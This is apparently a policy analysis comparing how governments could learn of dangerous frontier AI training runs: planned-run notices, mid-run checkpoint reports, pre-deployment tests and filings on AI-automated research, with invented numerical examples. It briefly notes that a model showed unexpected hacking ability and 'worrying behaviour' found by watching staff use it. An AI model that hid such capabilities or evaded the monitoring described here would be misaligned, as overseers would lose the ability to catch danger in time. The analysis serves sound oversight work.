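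The company's formal risk categories would not have pointed them to hacking either. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low and judged that the model had not crossed its thresholds for automating AI research or for helping to create novel biological weapons. It restricted the release, but not because its safety policy required it to. If the government had agreed in advance to act when the model crossed one of those thresholds, it would not have acted. An official who read a report organised around them in February might reasonably have worried about biological weapons instead of hacking.

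Even so, a vague report could have justified some preparation. In the earlier illustration, one frontier run in twenty is dangerous. If an unexpected jump in general ability is three times as likely in a dangerous run as in a harmless one, a report of such a jump raises the probability that the run is dangerous from 5 per cent to about 14. In the example, that is enough to justify strengthening defences, which required 8 per cent, but not a pause, which required 20. The factor of three is a guess, and researchers cannot estimate it better from one case. They would need a record of other training surprises, including those that turned out to be harmless, which companies have little reason to publish.

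A vague report also leaves officials unsure which defences to strengthen. They could probably have made best use of one by asking Anthropic for specific tests before internal use began. For example, they could have asked whether anyone with the right skills had tried to hack real software with the latest checkpoint, and what happened. Carlini seems to have recognised the danger after very little time with the model. If an earlier checkpoint did not yet have the ability, the answer would have been falsely reassuring, and officials would have needed to ask again a few weeks later.

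## Planned-run notice, mid-run reports and pre-deployment testing compared

Notice of a planned run reaches a government earlier than a mid-run report, but it relies on the developer's forecast of the model. Pre-deployment testing examines a nearly finished model but leaves little time to act on the results.

### Notice of a planned run

Belfield suggests eight kinds of information that a company could share before a frontier run, some of it publicly and some only with trusted bodies such as its home government:

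- the dates on which it expects training to begin and end
- the compute it expects to use
- a description of the pre-training data, including any biological sequences and any precautions against tampering
- the capability it expects, and whether the model will come near a risk threshold
- how it will monitor capabilities and risks during training
- the location, ownership, energy source and size of its computing clusters
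- its physical, personnel and computer security
- who will test the model, with what resources and for how long

Belfield argues for sharing this partly because it gives governments time to prepare. Governments used to learn of a powerful new model from the company's blog post, and he thinks officials who are always catching up may overreact. If testers, cyber defenders and police know when training will end, testers can keep staff free and the others can get ready for the release. Security agencies can help guard the cluster against spies from the first day.

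He also wants officials to check the items against one another. Scaling laws, which are regularities linking a model's performance to its compute and data, imply that the expected dates, compute, data and capability should be consistent. Officials would have reason to question a company that announced an enormous run but predicted a mediocre model. After the run, they could check whether outside testers got as many weeks as the company had promised.

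Officials can trust the compute figure more than the capability forecast. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out that a developer can estimate compute before a run, and that a cloud provider can verify the figure without revealing trade secrets. Companies can't easily get round a compute threshold, because using less compute generally produces a weaker model. Capability tests are a better guide to danger, but they are harder to carry out and need a model to test. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend that regulators use compute as a first filter to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, then use evaluations to decide which safeguards those models need.

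Compute is an incomplete measure of capability, even when used only as a filter. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. They still preferred to count only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually used about 1 per cent as much compute and developers repeat it many times. That was sensible advice in 2024, but models such as Kimi K2.5 have since shown that a model can be very capable despite a low compute figure.

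Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, written a few months before his list, describes measures that go beyond notice. A developer might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, much as the operator of a nuclear power plant does. Outside assessors could comment on it, and an unconvinced regulator could eventually refuse permission. Auditors could look for unannounced runs by sending cryptographic challenges to random chips in large data centres. A chip that failed to answer in time might be in use for a secret run.

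The company would have to explain its forecast in a safety case, and officials could reject a careless one. But neither side would have measured anything about the new model at this stage, so a regulator who refused permission would be relying on results from older and smaller models.

### Testing a nearly finished model

Tests before release are the most reliable because the developer has finished most of the post-training, added tools and built the safeguards. Testers no longer have to estimate how much the last weeks of training will improve the model, or guess whether it scored zero because it lacked knowledge or because it formatted a command badly. They can also attack the safeguards, which a mid-run checkpoint usually lacks. Government testers may have resources that companies don't. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* lists classified intelligence, secure computing environments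 and expertise in defending against cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Pre-deployment test results come late because testers wait for the model to get closer to the version customers will use. Each week they wait leaves one week less to act.

Governments can partly solve the timing problem by making companies wait for approval before releasing a model, so that officials who need an extra fortnight can have it. Under what Belfield calls release gate regulation, a regulator could withhold authorisation until the company had run more tests, added safeguards or post-trained the model on different data. Stan reports that Senate negotiators want a power to block unsafe models (*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

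Testing required only before a model's public release does not cover its earlier use inside the company. On September 16, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports and other organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders asking for mandatory, independent audits and more examination of models before companies deploy them, internally or externally. This would bring the tests forward, but a rule that kept staff from using a model until the tests were complete would also delay what companies learn from that use. Anthropic found Claude Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour by watching its staff use the model, after a day of deliberate testing had missed it. It would probably be better to let a small group use the model under close monitoring during the tests.

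### A numerical comparison

The figures in this example are invented. Pre-training takes 100 days, staff start using the model on day 130, and the company releases it on day 170. The government receives notice 30 days before training starts, a mid-run report on day 67 and test results on day 155. One run in ten produces a dangerous model. Acting costs 1 unit and avoids a loss of either 10 or 4 units if the model is dangerous. The table uses the same formula as the earlier illustration.

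| | Planned-run notice | Mid-run report | Pre-deployment test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time before internal use | 160 days | 63 days | −25 days |
| Lead time before release | 200 days | 103 days | 15 days |
| Dangerous runs that raise an alarm | 60% | 70% | 90% |
| Harmless runs that raise an alarm | 30% | 10% | 5% |
| Probability of danger after an alarm | 18% | 44% | 67% |
| Value if acting avoids a loss of 10 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.765 |
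| Value if acting avoids a loss of 4 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.225 |

For example, of every 100 runs, 10 are dangerous. Mid-run reports raise an alarm for 7 of those and for 9 of the 90 harmless runs, so the government acts 16 times and is right 7 times, or 44 per cent of the time. With a loss of 10, it avoids 70 units of harm at a cost of 16, a gain of 54 units per 100 runs. With a loss of 4, the gain is only 12 units. At that lower loss, an alarm from the planned-run notice is worth nothing, because acting requires a 25 per cent probability of danger and the notice gives only 18.

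These values count only if the action takes effect in time. With a loss of 10, the usable signals are:

| Response time | To act before internal use | To act before release |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | Notice, mid-run report | Notice, mid-run report, test |
| 45 days | Notice, mid-run report | Notice, mid-run report |
| 120 days | Notice | Notice |

The test is the best signal only for a government that can respond within 15 days and wants to prevent harm after release. The mid-run report is best for responses that take up to 63 days and must finish before internal use, and for responses that take between 15 and 103 days and must finish before release. Slower responses have to rely on the notice. With a loss of 4, the notice no longer appears in any row, and a government that needs 120 days has no usable signal.

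These rankings depend heavily on how well testing a checkpoint reveals danger. Mid-run reports might raise an alarm for only 30 per cent of dangerous runs, because the developer tests raw checkpoints or because most of the dangerous ability comes from post-training. Their value would then fall from 0.54 to 0.18, below the 0.27 for planned-run notice. The two are equal when mid-run reports raise an alarm for 40 per cent of dangerous runs. A government that accepts mid-run reports without requiring thorough elicitation could therefore do worse than if it relied on the company's original forecast.

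For simplicity, every action in the example has the same benefits and drawbacks. In practice, officials would choose different actions at different times. They might respond to a notice by asking for better security, to a mid-run alarm by asking for a pause, and to a bad test result by blocking the release.

### What the middle report adds

Most governments that demand mid-run reports would presumably also receive notice and test results, so the more relevant figure is the value the reports add to those two. Assume that errors in the three signals are independent and that acting avoids a loss of 10.

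| Action must take effect before | Response time | Value with notice and tests | Value with a mid-run report as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | 10 or 45 days | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Internal use | 120 days | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Release | 10 days | 0.765 | 0.777 |
| Release | 45 days | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Release | 120 days | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The mid-run report adds almost nothing for a quick action before release, because officials can wait for the pre-deployment test, and an earlier alarm rarely changes what they should do after seeing the result. If the action takes 45 days, or if it comes before internal use and takes up to 63 days, the report doubles the value of the government's information.

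Mid-run reports add value by correcting the developer's forecast. If the notice raised an alarm, the probability of danger is 18 per cent. A mid-run alarm raises it to 61 per cent, and a reassuring mid-run report lowers it to 7 per cent. If the notice raised no alarm, a mid-run alarm raises the probability from 6 per cent to 31 per cent. About 19 of the 27 units gained per 100 runs come from these runs, which had looked safe because of the developer's forecast. The rest come from dropping unnecessary precautions. Heim and Koessler accept precautions based on compute alone as long as regulators can later remove them, and a mid-run report could provide the evidence for doing so.

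Assuming that errors in the forecast and the mid-run report are independent overstates the value of the mid-run report. If nobody at the company has thought of a dangerous ability, both the forecast and the checkpoint tests will leave it out. The mid-run report adds most when someone other than the forecasters chooses its tests.

Mid-run reports also help testers time their work before release. If the developer doubles its chips on day 50, as in the earlier example, the rest of the schedule moves 25 days earlier, with release on day 145. Testers who keep to the dates in the original notice will deliver their results on day 155, ten days after the public gets the model. If the developer reports the change on day 50, testers have 95 days before release to rearrange their work.

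Testers can also decide what to look for. If they saw a few surprising hacking results at day 67, they would have nearly three months to find suitable software to attack and recruit people who can judge the attacks. Without those results, they might divide the same two weeks of testing equally between hacking, biology and deception.

Finally, mid-run reports let officials check the developer's predictions while there is still time to act on a bad one. Belfield wants companies to explain before a run how they will monitor it, because even good forecasts leave room for surprises. A mid-run report shows whether any have occurred. After release, comparing the forecast with the result mainly helps officials decide how far to trust the company's next notice.

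Officials will need help judging a company's error rates, because dangerous runs are too rare to reveal them quickly. Belfield notes that only a few companies can carry out frontier runs, and only once or twice a year each. If five companies each train two models a year and one run in ten produces a dangerous model, officials would need a decade to see ten. But they can score a company's numerical predictions of checkpoint results on every run, including harmless ones. A company that is repeatedly wrong about ordinary coding tests probably can't forecast hacking well either.

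### Burden, leaks and false reassurance

Belfield argues that notice costs a developer little because the company already has all the information on his list, and writing it down is cheap compared with training the model. The argument also applies to mid-run updates on compute and dates. It is weaker for checkpoint tests, because eliciting a model's capabilities well enough for a government may be work the developer would otherwise have left until later. Pre-deployment tests can be even more expensive if they delay a release.

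To compare the costs and benefits of checkpoint tests, suppose one unit in the example is $20 million, perhaps the cost of a short pause. The mid-run report then adds at most $5.4 million in value per run when acting avoids a loss of 10 units, and at most $2.4 million when it avoids a loss of 4. Reinforcement learning on the scale of DeepSeek's R1-Zero would cost about $300,000 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour, and running the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattack 128 times would cost up to $640,000. Three checks during a run, each including both, would cost up to about $2.8 million, which is worth paying in the first case but slightly too much in the second. A real frontier model would cost more to post-train, and a pause might cost far more than $20 million.

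Developers probably worry more about secrecy than expense. Competitors could work out release dates and costs from a notice, and Belfield recognises that they might change their own plans in response. A notice that led them to rush a release would make things worse. A description of the training data could also help copyright holders sue. Belfield proposes publishing less and giving governments the rest. For example, a company could say publicly whether its security was adequate and tell only the government how it protects the weights. He is less concerned about hiding the location of the largest clusters, because satellite images often show their power supplies.

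The secrets in a mid-run report are more dangerous. A competitor could learn from it how well an expensive run is going, and a thief could learn when a checkpoint has become worth stealing. Pre-deployment test results may include working attacks. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* favours reporting safety-critical information to industry and civil society as well as government, so that other developers can manage their own risks better. Sharing information that widely makes sense for a newly discovered kind of danger, but not for an unreleased model's scores.

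Governments can reduce the risk of leaks by keeping most of the evidence at the company. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal law, proposes a dedicated team to examine each developer's safety practices. The model is the Federal Reserve's standing supervision of the largest banks. Such a team could read detailed results on the company's premises and send its agency a short assessment. Examiners who work closely with one company can become too sympathetic to it, so ARI would rotate them and restrict job moves between the agency and the companies.

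False reassurance is harder to manage. In the example, mid-run reports raise no alarm for 84 of every 100 runs, and 3 of those 84 are dangerous. Suppose officials take precautions whenever a notice raises an alarm, and lift them if the mid-run report raises none. They will lift them for 26 of every 100 runs, of which about 1.8 are dangerous. If the burden of precautions is 1 unit per run and the loss from a dangerous run without them is 10, lifting them saves 26 units and gives up about 18 units of protection, so it is only just worthwhile. If the mid-run reports were a little less sensitive, officials would do better to keep the precautions.

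Governments should therefore treat reassuring mid-run reports more cautiously than alarming ones. A good result at day 67 might justify sending a few specialists home, since the agency can call them back, but the tests before release should still go ahead. A company might also cite a clean report in court after an accident, but under ARI's blueprint, no examination result would create immunity or a presumption against liability.

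### Reports on AI's part in research

Some recent proposals focus on how companies use AI to develop more AI, partly because of doubts about judging models one at a time. In its May 2026 *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models*, ARI recommended that the government review developers instead of individual models, because today's systems get their abilities from a combination of base models, compute and scaffolding (the software that connects a model to tools and manages its work).

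*Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, October 26, 2026) describes an ARI framework that would give Washington a closer look at AI's role in developing new models. ARI's August blueprint contains a detailed scheme of this kind, which copies the rules for publicly traded companies. Those companies file a report every quarter and another after any major event. AI developers would file quarterly figures on the automation of their research, plus a notice within four business days of discovering a material change.

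The filings would mainly contain figures that an auditor can check, such as the share of compute that goes to autonomous AI work and the share of that work a human reviews. Companies' own estimates, such as how many researchers the AI replaces, would only supplement these figures. Developers would also report whether people can still intervene before AI-produced work enters the next stage, and whether reviewers have enough time and information to judge it. The filings would be confidential, except for public summaries of the part on safety, evaluation and oversight. ARI would penalise knowingly false statements but never penalise a company just for a truthful disclosure, which should make companies somewhat less reluctant to report bad news.

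These filings could reach the government quickly. If the model in the example took over a large share of the company's research on day 140, and the company noticed at once, the government would learn of it by about day 146, nine days before the test results and 24 days before release. The filing would come too late to prevent harm at the start of internal use, but a mid-run report from day 67 could hardly have described how staff would be using the model on day 140.

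The filings would change officials' estimate of the danger from every run at once, but they wouldn't show whether a particular run was producing a dangerous model. Suppose a filing convinced officials that faster research had raised the chance of danger from 10 per cent to 20. The same mid-run alarm would then imply a 64 per cent chance of danger instead of 44. An alarm from the planned-run notice would imply 33 per cent instead of 18, enough to justify acting even when the avoided loss is only 4. Reports on research are therefore a useful addition to reports on runs but a poor replacement for them.

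ARI's blueprint would also let officials act during training. It covers developers that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations. Each developer's safety framework would have to specify when the company notifies federal authorities, so a regulator could require notice when a checkpoint reaches a threshold. In an emergency, senior officials could halt development immediately. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. A mid-run alarm with a 44 per cent chance of danger might justify the initial halt but not an extension. Officials could use the 72 hours to run a better test, but they would probably struggle to finish it, since METR usually takes one to two weeks for a careful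 round.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) also recommends that companies publicly share information about trends and risks in automated AI research, and that CAISI receive at least $84 million a year. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI evaluate models and measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. More money for testers would make all these disclosures, including mid-run reports, more useful.

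A House bill would take a more direct approach by requiring developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Whether this gave warning mid-run would again depend on how often developers test. By contrast, the accord that six AI companies signed with President Trump in September is voluntary. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

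### What the Manchester Compact would disclose

Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 in 2027 and wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four principles for AI that Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on November 30. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open with governments and the public about the risks they know of, and quick to report incidents. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI must be a force for good and be kept out of the hands of bad actors.

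The announcement doesn't mention notice of planned runs, compute figures or checkpoint results. A broad reading of the second principle would cover an alarming checkpoint, since the developer would know about it. But to get reliable mid-run reports, the governments would have to add a requirement that developers test during training and send the results by a deadline.

The third principle may be more useful. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), a transcript published by the MP Liam Byrne, the prime minister suggested that the independent experts could be "embedded within the AI labs". They could then see a run's progress without waiting for a formal report, but they might not be able to pass on what they saw. Byrne complained at the same hearing that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

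Burnham also quoted a letter from the AI Security Institute, which reported evidence that companies' use of AI to build their next models is speeding up development. But the Compact is not yet binding, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law. The institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and those standards could still include reports from training runs.
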